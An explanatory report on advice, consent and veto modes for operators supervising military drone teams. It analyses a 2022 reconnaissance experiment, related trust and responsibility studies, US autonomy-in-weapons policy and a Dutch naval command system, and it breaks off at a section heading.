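# Advice, consent and veto modes in the supervision of military drone teams: what the operator checks, decides and answers for

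## Advice, consent and veto: what each mode asks of the operator

Advice, consent and veto are three ways to divide a decision between an operator and a software agent. In military drone operations, the operator supervises one or more unmanned aircraft, and the agent is a program that flies a drone or a drone team, classifies what the cameras pick up, or proposes plans. In advice mode, the agent suggests an answer and the operator must enter the decision. In consent mode, the agent prepares the decision, which takes effect only when the operator approves it. In veto mode, the agent's decision takes effect unless the operator stops or reverses it. Older papers call consent "management by consent" and veto "management by exception", and a naval command system uses the same names as this report. Researchers often compare the three with a manual mode, in which the agent gives no help with the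 decision, though it may still fly the drone or detect objects. The agent's level of autonomy is how much of a decision it makes before a person must act.

### Why one operator must delegate

Interest in these modes comes from a staffing problem. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) described the Predator, a large armed American drone, as needing three people at the controls and a support staff many times larger. The goal was to have one person supervise several aircraft.

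Engineers call this kind of supervision supervisory control. The operator interacts with a computer from time to time, and the computer runs the process. Mitchell and colleagues divide the operator's work into five functions, usually performed in a cycle. The operator plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it for errors, intervenes when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learns something for the next cycle. For a drone team, this might mean choosing the areas to search, entering them, watching the map and camera feeds, redirecting a drone that has strayed, and drawing the next search area differently. Air traffic controllers work in a similar way, and can handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying.

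The number of drones one person can handle depends on how long each can do without attention. Mitchell and colleagues started from a formula for ground robots, the "fan-out":

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs on average to restore that performance. If each drone can run alone for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others during those six minutes, and so can supervise four in total.

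This is too generous, because people solve demanding problems one at a time and drones have to wait. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one (WTQ). It may wait while the operator works out what to do about it, but that time already falls within IT. Or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything (WTSA). The corrected formula is then

FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

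and a single minute of such waiting in each cycle brings the four drones of the example down to three.

An agent can help by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. Approving a prepared answer should take less time than working one out, and under veto a routine event may take none of the operator's time. But an operator who no longer has to look at each event may also notice less, which increases WTSA, the time vehicles wait because the operator hasn't noticed that they need attention. In a simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, this caused most of the waiting, and they inferred a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles per person. The limit varies with the vehicle. They cite an earlier study in which navy personnel managed up to twelve simulated Tomahawk missiles, which fly themselves, and they expected a lower figure for drones. *Teammates Instead of Tools*,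 a 2022 experiment by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues with four simulated drones, cites later work in which operators found even three hard to manage.

The SA in WTSA stands for situation awareness. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, give the usual three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting how it could develop. An operator might see that one drone has begun to circle, understand that it has found something, and foresee that its sector will go unsearched for the next few minutes. An operator who classifies every object by hand picks up much of this awareness along the way, while one who only reviews exceptions has to seek it out.

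Delegation changes the operator's work as well as removing some of it, a point that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes about automation in general. Bainbridge (1983), writing about automatic process control, found it ironic that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and yet expect that same operator to take over when conditions become abnormal.

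### The ten levels

Researchers still place the modes on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The familiar wording is a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*. That version is condensed below, with the modes added.

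| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time | Veto before the action |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | Veto after the action |
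| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if it chooses to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | |

Rebensky and colleagues put their veto mode at level 7, while Mitchell and colleagues put management by exception at level 6. At level 6 the agent announces what it is about to do, and the operator can prevent it during the veto window, the time between notice and action. At level 7 the operator learns of the action after the agent has taken it and can only undo it.

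Whether that difference matters depends on what the agent has done. The operator can correct a label on a map until someone relies on it. In the 2022 experiment, the participants used the labels to choose a convoy route at the end of a five-minute mission, so a level 7 veto left them time to repair most mistakes. A missile strike can't be reversed, so a level 7 veto over weapon release would have no effect. A level 6 veto can be just as ineffective if the time allowed for it runs out while the operator is busy with another drone.

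### One vehicle in four modes

Suppose a drone detects a vehicle beside a road, and somebody must mark it as friendly, neutral or enemy before a convoy sets out. Rebensky and colleagues built an interface for this sort of choice, although the targets in it were soldiers instead of vehicles. It had an "urgent" tab for open events and a "solved" tab for closed ones.

In manual mode the agent photographs the vehicle and places an event in the urgent tab. The operator opens the event, studies the picture, chooses one of the three labels from a menu and clicks to confirm. If the operator does nothing, the event stays in the urgent tab and the vehicle has no label.

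Advice mode keeps all of these steps, but when the operator opens the event, they also see a message such as "Stryker thinks this is an ENEMY" (Stryker is the drone's name). The operator should check this suggestion against the picture, and must still choose a label and confirm it. If the operator does nothing, the vehicle stays unlabeled, as in manual mode. Advice can be far more urgent. Inagaki also puts the collision-avoidance system of airliners at level 4. When it issues an instruction to climb, for example, the pilots are supposed to begin within five seconds, but the system cannot move the aircraft, and they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong.

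Under consent, the operator opens the same event and finds the label already selected in the menu. The operator should make the same check, comparing the picture with the label. If they match, the operator only has to click the confirm button. If they don't, the operator selects another label first. The vehicle still has no confirmed label until someone clicks the button.

Veto mode removes the event from the urgent tab. The agent finds the vehicle, labels it, confirms its own label and files the event under "solved". If the operator does nothing, the agent's label stands. To check the label, the operator must go to the solved tab, open the event and compare the label with the picture. If it is wrong, the operator must choose another and click a button to change it. With a level 6 veto, the vehicle would instead appear with a proposed label and a countdown, and the label would take effect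 when the time ran out.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

Consent and veto differ in their default, which is what happens when the operator does not get to an event. Under consent nothing happens, and under veto the agent's choice goes ahead. The two modes can look much alike on the screen, with the same picture, label and menu, and an operator who opens every event and checks it carefully would reach the same result in either.

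Suppose the agent reports 24 objects and mislabels two of them, the error rate in the scenarios of Rebensky and colleagues. Suppose the operator corrects every mistake in the events they open, but has time to open only 16, chosen at random. Under consent, the other eight objects remain unlabeled. Under veto, they keep the agent's labels, of which on average about 7.3 are right and 0.7 wrong. Veto therefore puts more correct labels on the map, but also some wrong ones that consent would have kept off. On these figures, veto is better unless one wrong label does more than eleven times as much harm as one right label does good. A wrong label could easily do that much harm in a decision to fire, but may well not in a count of vehicles.

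This is why an overloaded operator tends to make errors of omission under consent, failing to do something required, and errors of commission under veto, doing something wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe an overloaded officer who coordinates a ship's air defense. The officer may send orders to friendly aircraft too late to stop an attack on the ship, which is an omission. The officer may also fail to call off a weapon that is pursuing an airliner, in which case the person's omission becomes an error of commission by the whole system. In their simulation, management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but also more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

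This is only a tendency, since much depends on the decision. If an agent in veto mode marks an enemy vehicle as friendly and nobody corrects it, the team misses a valid target.

The default also determines what happens when the radio link fails and the operator cannot answer. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. This in effect made the default of consent mode a design requirement.

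None of these modes protects against an operator who answers without looking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to notice only what the automation flags. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as failing to search for evidence against the computer's solution, or disregarding that evidence. In consent mode, an operator who barely glances at the picture before clicking "confirm" on a preselected label can make the same error that people associate with veto. Manual mode is also vulnerable, because the agent still chooses what to photograph. If it flies past a vehicle without reporting it, an operator who watches only the event list will miss the vehicle too.

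### Different modes within one team

A drone team need not run in a single mode. Inagaki explains that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four classes of function, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In Rebensky and colleagues' manual mode, only classification was manual, and the drones flew, avoided collisions and detected targets on their own.

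*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes a simulated system in which one operator supervises about a dozen drones guarding an airbase, and each stage of each task can have its own mode. A drone's landing, for instance, might be fully manual, fully automatic, or automatic with a veto, which lets the operator disconnect the autopilot and take over. Saget and colleagues treat the choice of mode at a given moment as a second layer of authority, over which operator and machine may disagree. In the river-rescue system of Agrawal and colleagues, this authority takes the form of permissions. A supervisor may let a drone track a possible victim without asking first, and may withdraw that permission in weather its vision software wasn't trained for.

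A military drone team might thus navigate under veto, detect objects without any human step, and classify objects and release weapons only under consent. Rebensky and colleagues cite a broadly similar recommendation from Parasuraman and colleagues to use high levels of automation for gathering and analyzing information and lower levels for high-risk decisions and actions.

The recommendation is sensible, but the functions depend on one another. Suppose classification runs under veto and weapon release under consent. When the operator receives a request to strike "the enemy vehicle", the word "enemy" may come from a label that no person has checked. Unless the request prompts the operator to check the image, they approve the strike without having verified the classification it rests on. The description "by consent" would then be accurate only for the team's last step, weapon release.

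### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. A human is in the loop if the system cannot complete the decision without them, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. If the operator left the room, the decision would stop under consent but proceed under veto, so consent is closer to "in the loop" and veto is closer to "on the loop".

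Researchers do not always reserve "in the loop" for consent and "on the loop" for veto. Many count consent as "on the loop" because they use the phrase for the supervisor's general role, not for a particular decision. Agrawal and colleagues call their whole system human-on-the-loop, but at its lower autonomy setting a drone must get confirmation of a sighting before it starts tracking, which is consent. By contrast, Rebensky and colleagues excluded levels 8 and above on the grounds that the agent acts without a human in the loop at those levels, which implies that the human is still in the loop at level 7, where the operator has a veto.

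Manufacturers add to the confusion. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the defense company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. If the chief executive's description was accurate, the Altius ran in consent mode.

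Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The first match is rough because an operator can select a group once without approving each shot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system explicitly includes the operator-supervised kind, so American policy counts a weapon that picks its own targets subject to a veto as autonomous. That policy does not forbid such weapons outright. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop.

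### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" has at least three meanings, and writers on automation shift between them. Task responsibility concerns who has to perform a given check or choice. Inagaki means this when he imagines an operator asking whether a function belongs to them or to the automation. Causal responsibility is how far a person's choices determined the outcome. Accountability concerns who must answer for the outcome, under law, military discipline or public judgment.

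A change of mode can alter one kind of responsibility without altering the others. Rebensky and colleagues describe the operator's responsibilities as the same in manual, advice and consent modes, since in each the operator has to settle and confirm every label. This is true of task responsibility, but an operator who confirms whatever the agent has preselected contributes almost nothing to the result, so their causal responsibility shrinks even though their task stays the same. If a commander then switches the team to veto mode, that operator's task shrinks to optional double-checking, but their causal responsibility hardly changes because the labels on the map come out the same.

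The operator may remain accountable in either case. Rebensky and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, expect responsibility for mistakes in military human-agent teams to rest on the human operator. This presumably includes an operator whose only task is to double-check if they choose to. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. That duty applies to both the commander and the operator in every mode, but it does not settle how to divide blame between them, or how much blame the designer who chose the default should bear.

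Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The drones might then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they attack in a way that breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether, or how, even the commander who approved the original target would answer for it. The choice of each tank has passed from people to agents, and nobody has settled who is accountable for it.

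## A reconnaissance experiment that compared all three modes

Rebensky and colleagues had the same people do a simulated reconnaissance task in manual, advice, consent and veto modes, and counted the errors that got through in each. Consent and veto raised accuracy and lowered workload compared with manual mode, while advice barely changed either. Veto matched consent on accuracy, but participants corrected fewer of the agents' mistakes in veto mode.

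### The mission

Forty-nine people finished the study. The researchers, from Florida Tech, the company Aptima and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, analyzed data from 41 of them, whose average age was 24. A little over half of the 41 had no experience with drones and only 17% had more than five hours' experience, though most had played video games for years. Each person went through a slideshow of about ten minutes on the modes and a three-minute practice mission in manual mode. They then did four five-minute missions, one per mode, in an order that rotated from person to person so that practice and fatigue would not favor any mode.

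Each of the four simulated drones flew its own route over a desert settlement of houses and tents and photographed soldiers. The participant had to make sure every target got the right label and, at the end, choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. One screen showed the list of events and a map with the drones' paths and the targets found so far. The other showed live video from all four drones.

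The researchers scripted the agents' errors. Each mission had 26 targets, and the agents reported 24 and missed two. In the three modes where they also classified what they found, they mislabeled two of the 24. Detection and classification were each about 92% reliable, and participants had been told to expect roughly 90%. The researchers assigned the errors to different drones in each mission so that no drone would look consistently worse than the rest.

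The label menu was empty in manual and advice modes and had a label pre-selected in consent mode. In veto mode, events were filed automatically under the solved tab. The agent's message used the words "thinks this is" in advice mode and "marked this target as" in consent and veto modes. In every mode, a "reviewed" indicator showed which events the participant had opened.

Participants could also photograph any soldier they saw on the video whom the agents had missed. The photograph appeared in the urgent tab as "User has found something", and the participant had to label it without help in every mode.

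### Results

Accuracy in the table below is the percentage of targets correctly identified. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and their stress on a separate distress questionnaire. Higher scores are worse on both. At the end of the study, they rated each mode's effectiveness from 1 to 5.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
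|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Stress | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Wrong route chosen | 4 of 41 (9.8%) | 0 of 41 (0%) | 1 of 41 (2.4%) | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |
| Rated effectiveness | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto each did better than both manual and advice on accuracy, workload and stress. All twelve differences were statistically significant, with p values of 0.017 or less (the p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the mode had no effect). Manual and advice did not differ significantly on any of the three measures, and neither did consent and veto. Accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher with consent than with manual, or a little more than one target per mission. The degrees of freedom imply that these tests included 38 people, three fewer than the 41 in the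 analysis of trust.

Participants caught more of the agents' errors in consent than in veto. The more the agents did, the more of their mislabels went uncorrected, with the fewest in advice and the most in veto. Manual mode had no mislabels to correct because the agents did not classify. Participants found more of the missed targets in advice and consent than in manual mode, and the fewest in veto. Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for either result, and the counts are coarse because each mission had only two errors of each kind. In their discussion, they credit consent with the best record on mislabels, but in their results advice did better, and veto comes last in both.

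The figures for wrong routes only weakly support the conclusion Rebensky and colleagues drew from them, that advice and consent keep people involved enough to decide well. They had expected the most accurate maps to produce the best routes, and reached this conclusion when advice produced no wrong ones. But there were only seven wrong choices in 164 missions. Four people chose wrongly in manual mode and correctly in advice mode, and nobody did the reverse. If the mode made no difference, a split that lopsided among four people would still occur one time in eight. A single error on the map would also seldom have changed the choice, because ten enemies were spread over what were presumably three of the four routes, and one correct "enemy" label was enough to rule out a route.

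### What pre-selection changed

Advice and consent modes gave participants the same information at the same moment and with the same reliability. The screens differed only in that consent mode filled in the menu beforehand and used a different verb in its message. Accuracy was nevertheless four points higher in consent mode, and workload was almost seven points lower.

The most likely reason is time pressure. Participants had to handle 24 events in five minutes, or one every 12.5 seconds, while watching four video feeds. Pre-selection removed a step whenever the agent was right, which was in 22 of the 24 events. Advice mode added a message to read without removing any steps. One participant said it "still feels like manual", apart from giving an idea of what to look for.

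This kind of suggestion can raise accuracy only when the operator has time to look at the picture but would still choose the wrong label. If most of the losses in manual mode came from events that participants rushed or never reached, the suggestion would help little. The advice also appeared only after the participant opened an event, so it didn't help them decide which event to open first.

Pre-selection makes it easier to agree than to disagree. In advice mode, accepting the suggestion takes as many clicks as rejecting it, because the operator must pick a label from the menu either way. In consent mode, accepting takes one click, and rejecting also requires changing the label. In veto mode, accepting takes no action, while rejecting means first finding an event that is already closed. The share of uncorrected mislabels rose from advice to consent to veto, as expected if people under time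 pressure lean toward whatever takes least effort. A designer who fills in a menu in advance therefore makes errors of commission a little more likely but helps operators finish more events.

Because the verb changed too, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the menu. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" invited doubt. Many participants said they second-guessed themselves after a wrong suggestion in advice mode. The same people described consent mode as quicker and more accurate, although the agents made the same number of errors in both modes. An experiment that tested each wording with both an empty and a pre-filled menu would separate the two effects.

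Participants rated advice the least effective mode, significantly below even manual. Yet none of them chose a wrong route with it, and going by the order given in the results, they left the fewest mislabels uncorrected with it. They may have been rating how much work each mode saved them. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent could suit reconnaissance and advice could suit missile strikes. This makes sense because having to enter the decision gives the operator a reason to look at the picture, but the experiment did not test it.

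### Why consent and veto tied on accuracy

If accuracy counts all 26 targets, as seems likely, a veto team would have identified 22 of them, or 84.6%, without any input from its operator. That is about what participants averaged in manual mode, working through the events themselves. (Counting only the 24 reported targets, the agents alone would have scored 91.7%, more than participants averaged in any mode.) With operators taking part, teams averaged about 23.0 correct targets under veto and 23.2 under consent. Both modes start from the same 22 correct labels, and the operator can add at most four more by correcting two mislabels and finding two missed targets, so an average over all 26 targets doesn't show much about how operators handled those four.

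The number of mislabels that survive depends on how many events the operator opens and how well they look. If there are m mislabels, the operator opens each of them with probability r and, having opened one, spots the error with probability d, then the average number left is

E = m × (1 − r × d)

An illustrative mission has 24 events, two of them mislabelled, and the operator has a 0.8 probability of spotting a mislabel on opening the event. Under consent, the operator has to open every event to confirm it, so r is 1 and 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 errors remain on average. Under veto, an operator who opens a random half of the events leaves an average of 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.2 errors. This is three times as many as under consent, even though the agent and the operator's probability of spotting a mislabel in an opened event are the same.

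On an accuracy score over 26 targets, this gap of 0.8 labels amounts to only about three percentage points. An operator who ran out of time under consent and left one event unconfirmed would lose 3.8 points, more than the entire advantage, because a missing label lowers the score as much as a wrong one. But a convoy commander can see when a target has no label and not when a label is wrong, so two modes with the same accuracy can produce maps that deserve different amounts of trust.

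The advantage of consent in this example also depends on the operator checking the labels. If the operator began to click through the pre-selected labels and the probability of spotting a mislabel fell from 0.8 to 0.4, consent would leave 1.2 errors, the same as veto. The operator may also change labels that were right. If this happens to a fraction f of the correct labels the operator opens, consent leaves 0.4 + 22f errors and veto leaves 1.2 + 11f. Veto therefore leaves fewer errors when the operator wrongly changes more than about 7% of those labels.

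Rebensky and colleagues propose that agents show their confidence in each label, so that operators under veto know which events to review instead of opening them at random. If the agent marked six events as doubtful and both mislabels were among them, an operator who opened only those six would leave 0.4 errors, the same as under consent, with a quarter of the work. This works only to the extent that the agent's confidence is lower for the labels it gets wrong. Operators would be less likely to check a mislabel with a high confidence rating than if they opened events at random.

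### Targets that no agent reported

None of the modes shows the operator a target that the agent never detected. If the operator finds neither of the two missed targets in the example above, they add two errors in each mode, for totals of 2.4 under consent and 3.2 under veto. Most of the errors under consent would then be ones the consent step could not have caught.

The operator's only protection is to watch the video, and the mode affects how much time and attention are left for this. Participants unexpectedly found the fewest missed targets under veto, although most said that it helped them scan and monitor the drones. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency. The solved tab may instead have taken up some of the freed time, since one participant said that veto felt rushed because of the need to go back and confirm. Eye-tracking could have distinguished between these explanations,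 but the experiment recorded no gaze data.

Participants also did poorly in manual mode, probably because they were busy labeling. This suggests that an operator needs both spare time and a reason to keep looking, and consent mode gave participants some of both. For a commander, this means a record of approved labels shows only that the operator dealt with what the agents reported.

### Trust, or vigilance

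Participants also rated their trust in the agents after each mission, and the ratings hardly differed between modes (p = 0.26). As a second measure, the researchers counted the photographs that participants took by hand and treated a high count as a sign of distrust. They borrowed the idea from driving studies, in which taking over from an automated car indicates low trust. Participants took the most photographs in advice mode, followed by consent and then veto. The difference between modes was significant by itself (p = 0.039), but a joint test of both trust measures narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

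Taking photographs by hand is a doubtful sign of distrust, because it was also the only way to record a target that the agents had missed. The same act therefore counts as distrust in one analysis and as good performance in another. The agents missed two targets per mission, and participants knew the agents were fallible, so someone who took extra photographs was doing what a supervisor should do. The two modes in which participants took the most photographs were also the two in which they found the most missed targets.

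The same group studied trust in more detail in *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)* (Carmody, Ficke and colleagues, 2022), which examined how trust changed when a participant moved from one mode to another, again with four drones. Trust rose most in the move from advice to consent, and it also rose in the move from veto to manual, where the agents no longer classified anything. The participants' explanations centered on errors and false alarms they thought they had seen.

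Ficke (2023), in *The Examination of Factors that Influence Trust in a Multi-Agent Team Context*, analyzed 188 missions by 47 people, apparently from the 2022 experiment, and found that trust was lower in the advice and consent modes and under high workload. Trust was higher where the mission went well and among people who tend to trust technology. The two findings are compatible if trust was lowest in advice and only partly recovered in consent. In both of these modes the operator sees every agent error they can recognize, whereas under veto many errors stay unopened in the solved tab and so cannot lower trust.

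### How far the conclusions hold

Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent is the "sweet spot" between involvement and performance. They recommend leaving detection to the agents and keeping identification under human consent, and they note that Ruff and colleagues also found consent best in experiments published in 2002. The evidence that consent is better than the manual and advice modes is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than veto.

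Significant differences in accuracy, workload and stress support the first claim. Participants practiced in manual mode, which should if anything have helped that mode, but it still had the worst accuracy. The researchers' exclusion of eight participants is a concern. Two had limited English, but the other six were outliers in their trust ratings or in the number of photographs they took. Since that number cannot fall below zero, the outliers on it were probably people who took a great many photographs, and they were the most likely to have found missed targets. Ficke's analysis offers some reassurance. Its 47 participants match the original 49 minus the two with limited English, which suggests that it included the six outliers, and consent and veto were still associated with better performance. However, it does not cover missed targets, and its 188 missions by 47 people provide less information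 than 188 independent missions would.

Consent and veto did not differ significantly in accuracy, workload, stress or rated effectiveness, though workload was slightly lower under veto. The case for consent rests on the counts of mislabels and missed targets, which were not tested for significance, and on one wrong route under consent against two under veto. All three measures favour consent, and the review-rate arithmetic gives a reason to expect the difference in mislabels, so an advantage for consent is plausible. But a larger experiment with more agent errors per person could overturn that conclusion.

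The veto in this experiment was also mild, since participants could change a filed label until the mission ended. We can therefore learn little from the results about a veto that expires. The drones were also unarmed, and a wrong label meant only a lost point of accuracy and perhaps a badly chosen route in a simulation. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, argue that the skills and trust a team needs depend on how risky the tasks its members delegate are. In their example, people may trust a combat drone to fly and avoid obstacles but not to identify enemies and fire without approval. Higher stakes might lead operators to open more events under veto, which would narrow the gap with consent, or the added stress might leave them less able to keep up.

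Experienced crews might behave differently from participants trained with a slideshow, though it is hard to say in which direction. They would classify faster, which reduces the benefit of pre-selection, and would probably know better where agents tend to fail. The short missions are a more serious limit, especially for veto. They lasted only five minutes, and the agent's known error rate of about one in ten gave operators frequent reminders to check. An agent that mislabeled one target in 500 would give an operator almost no such reminders over a whole shift, and the experiment does not show how many solved events that operator would still be opening at the end.

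### Newer comparisons

No one seems to have repeated the four-mode comparison. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, which built the simulator with the Florida Tech researchers, lists no replication among the project's publications, and the group's later studies concentrate on how trust breaks down. Robbins-Roth, Carmody and DeLoach (2025) had one agent in a team let the participants down twice, then tried different ways of repairing trust. Blame was one of five themes in what the participants wrote afterwards. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces STAR-SKY, a newer air force testbed for studying changes of autonomy level during a task, but its results come from a pilot study.

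Some recent work makes advice look more useful than it was in 2022. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), an agent advised the operator on which action to take next. Participants believed they could manage 7.54 drones with this help and 6.83 without it, and reported no extra mental load. Such advice comes before the operator has chosen what to attend to, so it can save time that a suggested label cannot. The evidence is limited because the figures are beliefs about capacity, the p value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test and would be about twice as large in a two-sided one, and everyone completed the scenarios in the same order. The advice list also took a few seconds to update, and operators dealt with many detection alerts without it.

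*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports a clearer drop in workload. Participants in a simulated search for casualties rated their workload lower on all three scales with an AI assistant than without one. They also reported high trust in the assistant. However, the results consist only of participants' ratings, which cannot establish whether the assistant was right and so deserved that trust.

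A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), bears more directly on responsibility. Andersson and Othman showed 33 people simulated supply runs by an unmanned ground vehicle, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. The vehicle stopped at each possible obstacle. In one mission, which used consent, it stayed there until the operator chose "Continue Autonomously" or "Take over". In the other, it drove on by itself after a few seconds, and the operator could only watch. The operator did not have even a veto in that mission, so the thesis compares consent with having no say at all.

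Participants felt more responsible for the outcome when the vehicle asked them, with an average of 3.85 on a seven-point scale against 2.94 when it did not (p < 0.001). Their mental workload was practically the same, at 6.27 and 6.46 on a 20-point scale. Andersson and Othman warn against relying on the workload result. Participants who chose to take over never had to drive, because the scenario ended there, and the missions lasted only about ten minutes and included no other task.

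The participants also considered the system less reliable when it asked for their decision (4.66 against 5.15 out of seven), although the situations were the same. Andersson and Othman think a request for help may look like a weakness, as the word "thinks" may have done in the American experiment. A simpler explanation is that participants saw the vehicle drive on safely in the autonomous mission, but never learned the outcome in the other because the video stopped once they had decided.

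The thesis also gives a rough idea of how often people overrule an agent that is right. The road was clear in every case the analysis covers. Participants still took the controls 7.6% of the time when the drone's earlier picture agreed, and 31.8% of the time when it showed a truck or fallen logs that were no longer there. Taking the controls to be on the safe side is less harmful than entering a wrong label, so these figures can't be used directly in the review-rate example. But they suggest that the break-even point of 7% is within the range of real behavior, especially when an operator's two sources disagree.

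The conflicting picture did not significantly slow decisions, but a production error may explain this. In three of the four kinds of video, the drone's picture reappeared four to seven seconds before the request, so participants could decide early.

At the end, each participant divided 100% of the decision-making authority between themselves, the ground vehicle and the drone. On average they gave themselves 50.3%, which is consistent with having decided at every stop in one mission and at none in the other. Oddly, several gave themselves 100%. Participants also rated their responsibility in the mission without any controls at 2.94 on average, well above the bottom of the scale, even though they could not affect anything the vehicle did and so had no causal responsibility.

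## A naval command system that uses the same mode names

Rebensky and colleagues drew on a Dutch naval command system that also has advice, consent and veto settings. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) described the design, which came from the Dutch research organization TNO. In the system's CONSENT setting, the operator's job is different from approving a pre-selected answer. The system can also change settings by itself during a mission, which the agents in the drone experiment could not do.

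### Two assessments of every track

The operators work in a warship's command center and mostly watch other people's ships and aircraft. The system keeps a record, called a track, of each craft its sensors pick up. De Greef and Arciszewski (2009), in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, list the crew's tasks for each track. The crew determines the craft's type, identifies it as friendly, neutral or hostile, judges whether it threatens the ship, and decides whether to use force. The crew also has to keep watching, because it may need to change an aircraft's identification if the aircraft leaves its air lane.

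In this design, the operator and the machine both assess the tracks. The machine does so continuously, whether or not the operator is dealing with the same track, and stores its conclusions in a "system world view". The operator's conclusions go into a separate "user world view", and the software compares the two. Arciszewski and colleagues liken the machine to a virtual team member that builds its own picture of the situation. The user's view takes precedence over the system's, according to *Intelligent User Experience Engineering* (Neerincx, 2009), a set of lecture slides that uses the system as an example.

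### What each level means

De Greef and Arciszewski define four levels, and Neerincx adds MANUAL. The levels differ in who enters a result in the user's view and in whether the system alerts the operator. For identification, they work like this:

| Level | Who enters the identity | What the system tells the operator | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANUAL | Operator | Nothing | The entry stays as it was |
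| ADVICE | Operator | Its opinion, on request | The entry stays as it was |
| CONSENT | Operator | A warning when the two views differ | The entry stays as it was |
| VETO | Machine | An alert that it has acted | The machine's identity stands |
| SYSTEM | Machine | Nothing | The machine's identity stands |

Suppose a Dutch officer has marked an aircraft as neutral, and it then leaves its air lane and descends toward the ship. Under CONSENT, the machine changes its own assessment to "suspect" and alerts the officer that their assessments differ. The officer looks again and either changes the identity or keeps it. In the drone experiment's consent mode, an agent would already have selected "suspect", and the operator would have to check that judgment instead of forming one first.

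If the officer has not yet identified the aircraft, the signal alerts the officer to the missing identification. The machine provides its assessment unprompted and the officer must enter an identity, which is close to what Rebensky and colleagues call advice. No mode on the Dutch scale matches their consent mode, because the machine either leaves the entry to the officer or makes it alone. VETO is the nearest match between the two systems, and SYSTEM gives the machine more autonomy than any mode in the drone experiment.

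Different errors also get through. If an officer misidentified ten of 100 tracks and the machine independently misidentified eight, both would be wrong on fewer than one track on average, and the system would issue 16 or 17 warnings. An officer who settled every warning correctly would leave less than one error on average. One who always accepted the machine's answer would end up with its eight errors, and one who never did would keep their own ten. With pre-selected answers, the operator has to find the machine's eight mistakes among 100 labels without any warnings to show where they are.

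The Dutch arrangement takes more work, since the officer must first assess all 100 tracks. It is also much less useful if both parties make the same mistakes, which is likely when they rely on the same sensors. An aircraft broadcasting a false identity could deceive both without triggering a warning.

Results for "consent" in the two systems therefore can't be pooled. Pre-selection saves the operator work, while a disagreement warning gives the operator a second opinion but also another prompt to answer.

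### Authority by task and by track

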